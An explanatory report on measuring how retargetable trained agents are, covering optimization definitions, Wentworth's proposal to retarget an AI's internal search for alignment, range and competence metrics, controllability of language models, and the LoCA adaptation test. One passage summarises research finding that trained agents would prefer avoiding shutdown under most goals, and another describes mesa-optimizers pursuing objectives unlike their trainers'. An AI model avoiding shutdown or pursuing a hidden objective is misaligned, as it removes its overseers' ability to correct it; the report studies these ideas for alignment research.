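# Measuring How Retargetable a Trained Agent Is

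## What retargetability means and where the idea came from

Retargetability is the degree to which people can redirect an agent to new goals with limited changes while keeping it competent. An agent here is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a game-playing program. AI safety researchers took up the idea because, if a trained system pursues the wrong goal, engineers would like to change that goal without affecting the system's skills. Retargetability also bears on the theoretical question of whether a trained system plans in a general way or has only learned to do one job.

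Suppose a robot carries a vase to the left end of a shelf, finding the vase wherever someone has put it down and steering around chairs. Its owner now wants the vase on the windowsill instead. If the robot's software stores the destination as a pair of coordinates, the owner can overwrite those two numbers, and the grasping and steering will still work. If an engineer tuned every movement to that one shelf, there are no such coordinates to change, and a new destination could take weeks of rework. Both designs may perform equally well at the shelf, so watching the robot there wouldn't show which one it uses.

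An agent's *policy* is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. In many modern agents, a neural network computes the policy. Training sets the network's *weights*, which then stay fixed. An *activation* is a number the network computes anew for each input. A *goal* is an outcome, or a rule for scoring outcomes, that an observer can use to grade the agent's behaviour; the term does not imply that the agent has wishes or awareness. The *native goal* is the one the agent pursues before anyone intervenes. An *intervention* is any change someone makes to redirect the agent: a new input, edited activations, edited weights or further training.

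### Flint's optimizing systems

The vase robot comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), which is about what makes a physical process count as optimization. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any point in a broad set of configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate mid-run, the program will still arrive at 1.414. A crew building a house is another example, since the crew will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because a push to one ball changes where they all come to rest.

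Flint quantifies optimizing systems in three ways. Robustness is how many dimensions of the system one can disturb, and by how much, without changing where it ends up. Duality is how well an observer can separate the part that optimizes from the part being optimized, as with a robot and a vase. Retargetability depends on whether "only a microscopic perturbation" can turn the system into an optimizing system with different targets.

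The robot with its vase scores high on retargetability because a few tiny changes to key memory registers give it a new destination. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley scores low because, in general, no microscopic change will make it settle elsewhere. A tree falls in between, since it could be made to grow leaves of a different shape, but only by altering the genetic code in all of its cells at once.

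Flint does not say how to measure whether a change is "microscopic", and the examples show why this is necessary. The robot's entire control program is stored in memory cells too small to see, so replacing all of it would count as microscopic if the test were physical size, even though that amounts to building a new robot. Giving the tree a new leaf shape might take only a short change to its DNA, which is a small amount of information, but the change would have to be made in a very large number of cells. Whether a tree is nearly as retargetable as a robot or hardly more so than a ball therefore depends on the unit of measurement.

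The essay's conclusion adds to the first definition the condition that the altered system should be *equally robust*. This matters because, as Flint points out, many microscopic changes can wreck a robot, such as flipping a single bit in critical code. A change that stops the vase from reaching the shelf redirects the robot only if it now reliably delivers the vase somewhere else.

In a critical review beneath *The ground of optimization*, the reviewer argues that a target set only divides the world into success and failure, while agents are better described by a utility function, which ranks outcomes on a continuous scale. The reviewer is surely right about measurement. A yes-or-no test would give the same score to a redirected robot that leaves the vase a few inches from the new spot and one that drops it, even though the first did better.

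In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar made the first attempt to treat Flint's idea as a matter of degree. They worked in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. The "agent" is a pattern of live cells, and its surroundings are a context. A pattern is retargetable for a set of possible goals if, for each goal, some small change to the pattern produces one that achieves the goal in every context of a given set. A pattern is more retargetable when the goals are more numerous or more interesting, the range of contexts is wider, and the changes are smaller.

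One of their examples is a glider gun, a pattern that fires a stream of small moving shapes. Rotating it can direct the stream into any of the four quarters of the board, which is a small change when measured by the complexity of the instruction. Another example is a pattern that works as a general computer. Changing the input on its tape changes its output, and this change is small on every measure they considered: complexity, number of cells altered, and area affected. They did not settle on a measure, but they noticed a possible tension between retargetability and robustness, since a stray collision with the input tape can also redirect the computer.

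Researchers have not yet settled on the vocabulary. Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, lists retargetability as a measure of optimization strength on its reference page *Optimization*, but notes that researchers define optimization in different ways. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives "retargetable" a different, formal meaning and applies it to decision procedures and training processes rather than to trained agents, the subject of this report. In that paper, a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a fixed reshuffling of its settings turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

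They illustrate the property with a Pac-Man who can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Whenever an assignment of utilities makes death the best outcome, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best instead, so most assignments favour staying alive. A procedure that ignores its settings and picks an outcome at random also has this property, because it picks survival two times in three. The property therefore requires no competence, which distinguishes it from retargetability in the sense used here.

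### Wentworth's general-purpose search

Flint describes systems from the outside. A year earlier, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had defined an optimizer by its internals, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search. They worried that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, a *mesa-optimizer*, whose objective differs from the one its trainers used. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making these two objectives match. *Outer alignment* is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people intend.

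John Wentworth built on this work in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), which defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition doesn't specify how the process works, so it need not generate complete plans and throw out the bad ones, which is what many people picture when they hear "search". It also doesn't have to solve every conceivable problem. The definition covers only planning, not carrying out the plan or maintaining a *world model*, the information in an agent that predicts how its environment responds to its actions.

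Wentworth's example is finding a road route from Los Angeles to Seattle. A standard path-finding algorithm finds ways from Los Angeles to intermediate points such as Sacramento or San Francisco and builds on those, rather than listing whole routes and comparing them. Getting to Sacramento is the same kind of problem as getting to Seattle, so the same procedure can handle both, provided Seattle isn't built into it as the endpoint.

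Wentworth argues from this that training should favour retargetable search. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, and a policy that needs fewer weights fixed at particular values occupies a larger share of the possible settings, so training is more likely to find it. If the training tasks vary widely, a compact policy has to reuse a few general parts. Breaking problems into subproblems is useful for nearly all tasks, and a network can do this with far fewer fixed weights if it has one procedure that accepts any subgoal instead of a separate planner for each. Hubinger and colleagues had already made the compactness argument for learned optimizers in general. Wentworth added the argument about subproblems as a reason to expect the optimizer to accept new goals.

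As Wentworth says, the argument holds only if the architecture is expressive enough and the environment is varied enough. Even then, it shows only that recursion rewards a procedure that accepts the subgoals that come up in training. A route finder that calls itself with Sacramento as a subgoal has to accept any place on the map, but the argument doesn't show that it must accept "the most scenic road" or "a route that avoids tolls". So even if the argument is right, one still has to find out which goals the search accepts.

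The motivation for measuring retargetability is a proposal Wentworth had published five days earlier. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) assumes that an advanced AI will have an internal concept for something worth aiming it at, such as what its user intends, and that it will contain a retargetable search process. Engineers with good enough interpretability tools, which are methods for reading a network's internal workings, would locate both and make the concept the goal of the search. This would solve the inner alignment problem, because they would be setting the system's objective directly. They would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Even so, retargeting the search was still the last step of Wentworth's alignment strategy in *The Plan* (2025).

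In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth explained that engineers would redirect only the "outermost call", the search for the overall goal, and let the system set its own subgoals. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the systems people care about would contain such a search, partly because efficient search may rely on shortcuts specific to one goal.

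The proposal needs much more than retargetability alone. If a system's search accepts only locations on a map, users cannot give it their intentions as a goal. If it accepts the new goal but pursues it badly, the system is safe but its owners will not want to use it. Retargeting is also much easier if it requires changing a handful of activations rather than millions of weights scattered across a network.

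### Planning that serves only one goal

*Task-specific planning* means looking ahead with machinery that works only for the goal, or the narrow set of goals, on which the agent was trained. It can be sophisticated. For example, a navigation program might store the distance to Seattle from every junction in the country. At each junction, it looks several turns ahead, drops any branch blocked by a road closure, and takes the branch that ends nearest to Seattle. Because it compares routes and adjusts to closures, it would arguably count as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But sending it to Denver would require replacing every distance in the table, whereas a program with general-purpose search would need only a new destination.

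The two programs might choose the same roads on trips to Seattle, so evidence that an agent looks ahead is not evidence that it could do so for a different goal.

Easy redirection does not settle the matter either. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes an attempt to follow Wentworth's recipe on a network of about five million weights, trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game of survival and crafting. Editing activations failed to change the agent's goal, but it did change when the experimenter trained a copy further on a new reward, such as killing cows, and moved the most-changed weights back into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy. The study concludes that the agent had goal-specific reflexes that could be strengthened, and reports finding no long-range planner that would accept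 an arbitrary goal. Each transplant changed few weights, but producing it took 50 million steps of extra training on the new goal.

Whether language models use general-purpose search is an open question. In the discussion of *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026), one commenter argued that agents built from these models definitely do, to the extent that they are agents. Another attributed most of their performance on unfamiliar inputs to a huge number of shallow circuits.

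### Three measures and a notation

Retargetability has three measurable parts. *Range* is the share of goals in a stated set that people can steer the agent to. *Retained competence* is how well the redirected agent does on its new goal, relative to a stated baseline. *Intervention size* is a stated measure of how large the change is, such as the number of activations edited, the bits needed to specify the edit, or the steps of further training. Where in the agent the change is made also matters. Range and intervention size correspond to Krakovna and Kumar's set of goals and size of change. Retained competence replaces Flint's "equally robust" and allows for partial success.

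A little notation keeps the parts together. Write G for the *goal family*, the stated set of goals, and give each goal g in it a weight w(g), with the weights adding up to 1. Write i for an intervention and c(i) for its cost. S(g, i) is the agent's score on goal g after intervention i, averaged over a stated set of starting situations, and B(g) is the baseline score for that goal. A common choice for B(g) is the *specialist baseline*, the score of a comparable agent trained directly on g. In the simplest case, where a score of zero means no success at all, retained competence is

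R(g, i) = S(g, i) / B(g).

Now fix a required level of competence r and a budget k. A goal counts as reached if some intervention that costs no more than k gives a retained competence of at least r. The range at that level and budget is

P(r, k) = the sum of w(g) over all goals g in G that count as reached.

The values of P for every r and k make up the agent's *retargetability profile*.

Suppose the vase robot's goal family is twenty resting places, each with weight 0.05, and the budget allows overwriting two numbers. At sixteen of the places, the robot does at least 90% as well as a robot built for that place. At the other four, which are high shelves, it does half as well. Then P(0.9, two numbers) is 0.8, and P(0.5, two numbers) is 1. The robot whose engineer tuned it to a single shelf scores 0.05 at both levels, and would score 0 if its native goal were not in the family.

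Both figures for the first robot depend on the experimenter's choices. Dropping the high shelves from the goal family raises the robot's range at the 90% level from 0.8 to 1, with no change to the robot. The definition also refers to *some* intervention within the budget, and no experimenter can try them all. A measured profile is therefore a lower bound, because an untried intervention might reach a goal that the tested ones did not.

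## Range: which new goals an agent can be steered to

To measure range, an experimenter first chooses a weighted family of goals and a set of allowed interventions, then tries the interventions on each goal and reports the weighted share of goals reached. Trying the interventions takes most of the work, but the two initial choices can move the result from almost 0 to 1 for the same agent.

### Choosing the goals

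One example is a robot that starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. A memory slot holds its destination. The robot moves there sideways first, then vertically, and stops. The only intervention allowed is to write a new destination into the slot before the robot sets off.

Suppose first that each goal is a single square. The robot can reach all eight squares besides the start, so its range is 1.

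A goal could instead be to visit square A and then square B. There are eight choices for A and seven for B, which gives 56 goals. If the experimenter can write only one destination, the best option is to write B, which works only if the robot passes through A on the way. This works for "bottom middle, then centre", because the robot moves sideways first, but not for "centre, then bottom middle". Only 10 of the 56 pairs work, so the same robot's range falls to about 0.18. If the experimenter may write a second destination when the robot reaches the first, the range returns to 1, but the experimenter is then keeping track of the plan for the robot.

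Finally, the goals can be arbitrary reward functions, which assign a number to every move in every square. There are infinitely many of these, but many call for the same behaviour, so we can count behaviours instead. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that for any choice of a non-empty set of moves in each square, some reward function makes exactly those moves optimal. If we count only the cases with a single best move in each square, five possible moves and nine squares give 5 to the power 9, or 1,953,125, different goals. The slot can hold nine destinations, which produce nine behaviours, so the robot behaves optimally from every square for nine of these nearly two million goals.

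That tiny share is a weak criticism of the robot, because most of those goals are nonsensical, such as "left from here, up from there, and into the wall in the corner". For the same reason, a large family of goals isn't automatically a better test.

The family of all reward functions also doesn't contain every goal a person might have. The reward functions counted here are *Markov*, meaning they score the current square and move with no memory of what came before. For "visit A, then B", the right move from the middle of the grid can depend on whether the robot has already been to A. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. They proved that each way allows tasks that no Markov reward function can express. *On the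 Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives a simple case, "always go in the same direction". If always going up and always going right are both optimal, then so is any mixture of the two, which the task forbids.

Researchers usually write ordered goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. A common test is LetterWorld, a seven-by-seven grid with letters at random positions (*One Subgoal at a Time*, 2025). *DeepLTL* (2024) trained an agent there on sequences of at most three steps, each naming a letter to reach and letters to avoid. The agent then did well on instructions to visit twelve letters in order, and did better than the agents it was compared with. So a family of ordered goals can extend far beyond the goals used in training, and the experimenter also needs to state the length of the sequence, or goal depth. Avoidance makes the task harder for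 some agents than for others. On goals of the form "reach b without touching a, then d without touching c, then f without touching e", *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) reports success rates of 0.73 for an older agent and 0.95 for both DeepLTL and its own agent.

When the goals form a continuum, such as every position in a building, it is impossible to test them all. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) draws feasible goals at random, runs the agent on each, and counts a success if the agent comes within a set distance of the goal. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides the goal space into a regular grid and draws 30 goals from each cell, so that the sample can't miss a whole region by chance. Sampling adds statistical error. If an agent reaches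 60 of 100 randomly drawn goals, the share of all feasible goals it can reach could easily be ten points higher or lower than 60%.

These studies report *coverage*, which is similar to range but not identical. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) defines coverage as the average probability of success over goals drawn from a chosen distribution, uniform by default. An agent that always reaches half the goals and never reaches the rest has a coverage of 0.5, and so does an agent that reaches every goal half the time. Range at a required level of competence distinguishes them. If the agent must succeed nine times in ten, the first has a range of 0.5 and the second a range of 0.

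The chosen distribution serves as the weights w(g), which can determine which of two agents looks better. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) lists 512 goals for the survival and crafting game Craftax and 136 for a simpler version of it, all weighted equally. The goals range from standing next to a tree to standing next to the final boss. An agent that learned only from the goals it had been told to pursue did relatively well in the simpler game but poorly in the full game, where an agent that updated its estimates for every goal after every step overtook it.

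The two games differ in more than their lists of goals, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the lists caused the different results. But Matthews and colleagues found a similar split within the full game, where the agent that learned about all goals at once made progress on many hard goals but often did worse than the other agents on easy ones. Putting most of the weight on easy goals could therefore reverse the agents' ranking.

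Weighting all goals equally can also favor skills that count toward several goals. The Craftax list counts holding four pieces of wood and holding five pieces as separate goals, so an agent that is good at gathering gets credit for the same skill several times. An experimenter who cares about variety could let all the wood goals share a single weight. There is no correct weighting, but a reported range means little without the goal list and the weights.

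### Supplying the goal

Rohin Shah, responding to Flint's essay on optimization, suggested that the generality of a system's intelligence depends on the number and diversity of the tasks it can solve and on how well it performs them. He treats a task as an environment together with a set of target configurations. His notion of generality roughly combines range and retained competence.

Flint liked the definition but pointed out that the system has to get information about the goal from somewhere. Strictly speaking, a vase robot with different coordinates in memory is a different object, so no single object has solved the tasks of putting vases in different places. Flint suggested thinking of a function that takes a goal and returns an agent, which the experimenter then places in the environment. Flint added that each agent should solve its task in a reasonably broad range of environments.

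Shah agreed and noted that this also accounts for motivation. A person may be able to lock puppies in cages but never do it, so their behaviour alone would not reveal the ability. Asking what the agent would do if its goal changed avoids this problem.

A range test evaluates a map from goals to agents, so the experimenter has to fix the allowed interventions in advance. If those include training a new specialist for each goal, every agent has a range close to 1, even one with random weights. If they include dictating each movement, the test measures the competence of whoever is dictating. Even an agent designed to accept goals is limited by their format. For example, one that takes its goal as a vector of numbers can only receive goals that such a vector can express.

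The map also has to change the goal, and some steering experiments change only the route to it. In the grid-world experiment of *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), a network learns to walk from a start square to a goal square, and the experimenters then edit its activations so that it prefers one of two routes to that same square. *Behavior Uncloning* (2026) reports a similar experiment with four routes, in which an edit to the weights of a simulated robot's policy raised the rate of success by the requested route from 21.5% to 72.3%. Each route can count as a goal if the agent is scored by route, but then the family of goals has only two or four members, and reaching a high share of them doesn't show whether the agent could be steered to a different destination.

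Training maps goals to agents, since a designer puts in a reward function and gets out a policy. Turner and Tadepalli study this map. Their procedures take a parameter, such as a list of utilities, and return a probability for each outcome. In their sense, retargetability from a set of outcomes A to a set B requires a single permutation of the parameter's entries that turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. They count such permutations to see how strong the tendency towards B is. If n different permutations each do this, and no new setting is produced twice, then at least n times as many settings in the parameter's *orbit* (the set of all its rearrangements) favour B as favour A.

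In the Pac-Man example, A is dying to the ghost and B is reaching the cherry or the apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. In two of them, the ghost gets the 10, and an agent that picks the best outcome dies. In the other four, a fruit gets the 10 and the agent survives. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's turns the two fatal assignments into four different survivable ones, so n is 2 and survivable assignments outnumber fatal ones two to one.

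The same example shows that this count differs from range. An agent that maximizes utility can be sent to any of the three outcomes by giving that outcome the 10, so its range over the three is 1. Yet by the formal definition it is not retargetable from the fruit back to the ghost, because no single permutation sends it to the ghost both when the apple was best and when the cherry was best. Swapping the ghost with the cherry, for example, works when the cherry was best, but when the apple was best the agent still heads for the apple.

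Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, to show how retargetability depends on the training process. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too little to leave the first room, so changing the value of items elsewhere could not redirect the agent to them. Go-Explore explores far more and could probably train agents to fetch whichever items the designer valued. Both cases concern changing the reward before training. But once Go-Explore has trained a network to fetch a key, there might be no way to edit the network so that it fetches a sword instead.

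Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, applied the count to a narrower family: the reward functions under which everything the agent did in training was optimal. They then considered a new situation in which the agent could shut down. The agent would receive the reward for shutdown only once, but could repeatedly receive the reward for a state it can return to. If shutdown is the better choice under a goal, swapping these two rewards therefore makes staying on better, provided the agent cares enough about the future. With n such states, avoiding shutdown is better under at least n out of every n + 1 goals in the family, which is 90% when n is 9. The result assumes that the agent has learned a goal drawn at random from the family, and that it cannot reach anything it saw in training from the new situation. The result describes which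 choice is better under most goals in the family, but does not show whether anyone could give the agent a different goal.

### Reachable and controllable sets

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems, has its own terms for range. *GenCtrl*, an Apple project (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), adapts them to language models and image generators. It treats a conversation as a system that someone is trying to steer. The opening text is the initial state, the user's prompts are the control inputs, and a program measures a value for each reply, such as its length or a formality score from 0 to 1.

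The *reachable set* from a given opening is the set of values that some sequence of inputs can produce after a given number of turns. A system is *controllable* on a set of values if it can reach all of them from every opening. This is a strict requirement, so Cheng and colleagues also define a weaker version, in which a value counts if the system can reach it from at least a fraction 1 − α of openings. In their example, a user asks for sentences of one to ten words, and there are four possible openings. If the model can produce lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from three of the four openings, and any other length from at most two, those four lengths are the controllable set for α = 0.25.

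Nobody can try every prompt, so the reachable set has to be estimated from a sample. Suppose the experimenter divides the possible values into N bins and decides to ignore any bin that fewer than a share p of the prompts would hit. The chance that m random prompts all miss a bin of probability p or more is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance that they miss at least one of N such bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping this below an allowed failure probability d gives the bound

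m ≥ max(N, log(d/N) / log(1 − p)).

With ten bins and p = d = 0.05, log(0.005) / log(0.95) is about 103.3, so 104 prompts are enough. Cheng and colleagues checked this case on Gemma3-4B, a small language model from Google. They used 10,000 replies to approximate the true reachable set, then ran the sampling procedure 200 times. About 40 prompts were enough, so the bound was about 2.5 times the number needed.

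Using a hundred bins instead of ten raises the number of prompts needed only from 104 to 149. Rare outcomes raise it much more, to 5,296 prompts for ten bins if the experimenter wants to catch everything that one prompt in a thousand would produce. Measuring controllability also takes more prompts, because the experimenter has to estimate a reachable set for each of many openings and keep the values common to all. At the settings Cheng and colleagues used, this takes at least 57 openings, and so more than 5,900 conversations.

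They tested three small language models from 2025 (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) on simple-sounding tasks, with α set to 0.1. In one task, the model had five turns to write a very short story at a requested level of formality, with feedback after each attempt. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three was controllable over the whole formality scale. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were, but SmolLM3-3B still was not. The models often overshot, becoming too formal after being told they had been too informal.

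A model's results on one task did little to predict its results on another. When asked for a string of one to ten characters, Gemma3-4B did best of the three models and was controllable on 80% of the lengths. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, between two and ten letters, Gemma3-4B was controllable on 61% of the averages, SmolLM3-3B on 18% and Qwen3-4B on 7%. But when asked for an odd or an even number, Qwen3-4B was fully controllable and Gemma3-4B was not. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number but was not fully controllable either, because its success depended on how the conversation had opened. Within the Qwen family, controllability increased with size up to the largest model tested, which had 14 billion parameters, so today's much larger models may well do better.

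Image generators had trouble with counting and placement. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5 objects. Cheng and colleagues found that placing an object in a requested part of the picture was harder still. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced the full range of colour saturation levels, so they were controllable in principle, but the correlation between the level requested and the level produced was below 0.1. Each level could be reached with some prompt, but generally not the one that asked for it. In Flint's terms, a map from goals to inputs exists, but it isn't the obvious one, so a user would have to find it by trial and error.

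A change redirects an agent's goal only if it brings about a new outcome from many starting situations, with different actions where the situation requires them. Even a perfect score on these tasks would not meet that standard. The formality of a reply is a property of the reply itself, and the model can produce it without overcoming anything in its surroundings. Similarly, an engineer might be able to set the vase robot's arm to any speed, and the robot might still deliver every vase to the same shelf.

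Controllability covers part of this, since it requires success from nearly every opening. But the definition lets the experimenter use a different input for each opening, and the openings in these experiments were unrelated to the task. The framework could still measure an agent's range. The inputs may be activation edits as well as prompts, and the measured value could be the square where a robot ends up.

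### What a failed attempt shows

An agent may fail to reach a new goal because the goal is impossible, like a position inside a wall, because the agent has no setting that leads there, or because the experimenter didn't find a setting that does. Only the first two reasons are facts about the agent and its world, and a failed trial alone doesn't distinguish them from the third.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, ran an experiment that isolates the third reason. They split a user's disappointment with a generative model into two gaps. The first is between the best conceivable output and the best the model can produce. The second is between the model's best and what the user gets. To measure the second gap alone, they took images from ten image generators and asked people to recreate each one by writing prompts for the same generator, so they knew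 the model could produce every target.

Users made five attempts at each of 554 target images, and other people rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. Practice helped only a little. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and rewriting the first prompt without knowing the target produced more than half of that improvement. When Vafa and colleagues let users choose among suggested images instead of rewriting prompts, results on their benchmark more than doubled, so the first failures did not show the limit of what the models could be steered to.

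Likewise, if an experimenter edits one layer of an agent's network and reaches 30% of the goals, the network's range under all edits of that size is at least 30%, and a better method might reach 90%. The GenCtrl bound lets the experimenter declare a value unreachable with 95% confidence, but only in the sense that fewer than a share p of the prompts from the chosen distribution lead to it. Cheng and colleagues say that this guarantee does not carry over to a different distribution. Random sampling would miss rare inputs such as a carefully designed edit.

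In a few cases, a failure is conclusive. The grid robot has only nine possible destinations, so trying all nine settles what its memory slot can do. For a large network, the best available check is to run the same method on a comparable agent known to be redirectable. If the method finds the goal slot there but not in the agent under test, the failure is at least some evidence about the agent.

The figure is a safe lower bound only if the successes are real. An experimenter who tries a thousand edits for each goal and keeps the best score will sometimes keep a lucky run. To avoid this, the experimenter can choose the edit on one set of starting situations and score it on another. *Policy Gradient Steering* takes a similar precaution by using separate validation data to choose the strength of each edit.

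## Retained competence: how well the agent pursues the new goal

Suppose someone redirects the vase robot from its shelf to the windowsill, and it delivers the vase in 60 of 100 trials. That could be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the windowsill is to reach. An experimenter has to compare the score with a baseline to interpret it, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion.

### Baselines and the normalised score

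The usual floor is the score of an agent that picks its moves at random. The agent's score on its native goal shows how capable it was before anyone intervened. The specialist baseline is the score of an agent trained on the new goal, usually with the same architecture and amount of training as the agent under test. The best achievable score is what a perfect agent would get. A path-finding program can compute this exactly in a small grid, but nobody knows it in most realistic environments.

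Simply dividing the agent's score by the specialist's works only if a score of zero means no competence. Suppose the new goal is to leave the vase anywhere on a large carpet, and a robot driving around at random does this 80% of the time. A redirected robot that succeeds 90% of the time, against 100% for a specialist, gets a ratio of 0.9, although it has closed only half the gap between chance and the specialist. Subtracting the random score fixes this:

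R(g, i) = (S(g, i) − S_random(g)) / (S_specialist(g) − S_random(g)).

The score is 0 for an agent that performs at chance and 1 for one that matches the specialist. The carpet robot gets 0.5. A negative score means the agent does worse than chance, perhaps because it is still heading for its old target.

Suppose the robot reaches the windowsill 60% of the time, and random driving gets the vase there 5% of the time. The table shows the formula with three different baselines in place of the specialist.

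| Baseline | Baseline's success rate | Robot's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own record at the shelf | 95% | 0.61 |
| A perfect robot at the windowsill | 80% | 0.73 |
| A specialist trained for the windowsill | 62% | 0.96 |

If the required level is 0.9, the robot fails when compared with its own record but passes when compared with the specialist. The owner will get worse service than before, but the comparison with the specialist shows that this is almost entirely because the windowsill is hard to reach, and that training a new robot would hardly have helped.

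The specialist is the better baseline for retargetability because it controls for the goal's difficulty, but it makes the result depend on how good the specialist is. In the Craftax weight-transplant experiment, the edited agent matched a copy trained further on the new reward, so its score against that copy would be about 1. The score would also be about 1 if both agents had done the new task equally badly. Reporting the best achievable score as well therefore helps, where it can be computed. If the specialist barely beats chance, the denominator is close to zero, and a few lucky trials can change the result dramatically.

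### Reward devaluation

Psychologists who study animal learning have an older form of this test, called *reward devaluation*, in which they change what an outcome is worth to an animal and see whether its behaviour changes in response. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a rat that has learned to find water in a maze. The experimenter moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old location after minimal further training, psychologists take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal. If it keeps going there, the behaviour looks like a habit.

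The speed of the change matters because habits also fade. A rat that keeps finding a spout dry will eventually stop running to it, whether or not it ever represented the water as a goal. Only a quick change suggests that the rat combined what it had just learned about the water with what it already knew about the maze.

A devaluation test is easier to pass than a test of retained competence. A rat that abandons the old location and then wanders about still passes the devaluation test, because its behaviour did depend on the water being there. To show retained competence, it would also have to reach the new location efficiently.

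### The LoCA test

In *The LoCA Regret* (LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation), Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) adapted this idea to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. They wanted to distinguish *model-based* methods, which learn a world model and plan with it, from *model-free* methods, which learn directly which actions have paid off.

The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching either one ends the run. T1 pays 4 at first and T2 pays 2, so from almost anywhere the best plan is to go to T1. Later the reward at T1 drops to 1 while T2 still pays 2, so the best plan from almost anywhere is now to go to T2. There is also a small zone around T1 that the agent can enter but not leave. The experiment has three phases:

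1. The agent trains with T1 worth 4, starting from all over the environment, until it has stopped improving.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1, and the agent trains only from starting points inside the zone around T1. It can discover that T1 now pays less, but it never sees T2 or the route there.
3. The agent trains with the new rewards from starting points that let it explore everywhere. At regular intervals the experimenter pauses the training, starts the agent about halfway between the two end points, and records how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

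If f_j is the share of runs that reach T2 in the j-th test, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests, then

LoCA regret = the sum over all tests of (1 − f_j) × Δ.

Suppose the tests are 1,000 steps apart and the agent reaches T2 in none of the runs in the first test, half in the second, and all after that. Its regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 steps. A regret of zero means that the agent went to T2 in every run from the first test on, before the third phase had taught it anything. To do that, it must have combined what it learned about T1 becoming worse with its older knowledge of T2, and changed its route in places it had not visited since T1 became worse.

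Van Seijen and colleagues first tried this on a grid of 100 squares. A method that kept a table of what each move does and fully recomputed its plan from it had zero regret. It still had zero regret when they made it learn ten times more slowly or added irrelevant information that multiplied the number of states by five. Two standard model-free methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, had regrets of about 14,900 and 39,500 steps.

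Having a model did not guarantee low regret, though. A method that predicted five steps ahead had a regret of about 34,800, compared with 1,700 for a similar method that predicted a single step. Where an agent will be in five steps depends on how it acts in between, so the five-step model's predictions assumed the old policy. It could not predict what would happen if the agent acted differently.

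They then tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model and searches through it, on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to get up a hill. At the time, MuZero held the best results on a standard set of Atari games. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom with the cart almost at rest. MuZero's regret was about 2,200 steps at its best setting and up to 6,100 at others, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method. So MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa but did not switch at once, even on a task far simpler than most Atari games.

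### What the regret does not measure

The regret scores don't show that MuZero is about three times closer to ideal planning than Sarsa, according to Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, a follow-up that shares some authors with the original study. In the third phase the agent sees the whole environment again, so nearly any learning method will adapt eventually. A method may adapt faster because it explores better or represents its surroundings better, and neither requires a world model. In their view, one can tell from a method's regret whether it adapts without relearning, since the regret is then zero, but little else about model-based learning.

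They therefore replaced the regret with a yes-or-no verdict. Their version measures the agent's average reward in every phase, from starting points throughout the environment, and compares it with the best policy's. A method is adaptive if it gets close to the best possible reward in both the first and second phases. If it does so only in the first, it is non-adaptive, and if it fails even in the first, the test is inconclusive.

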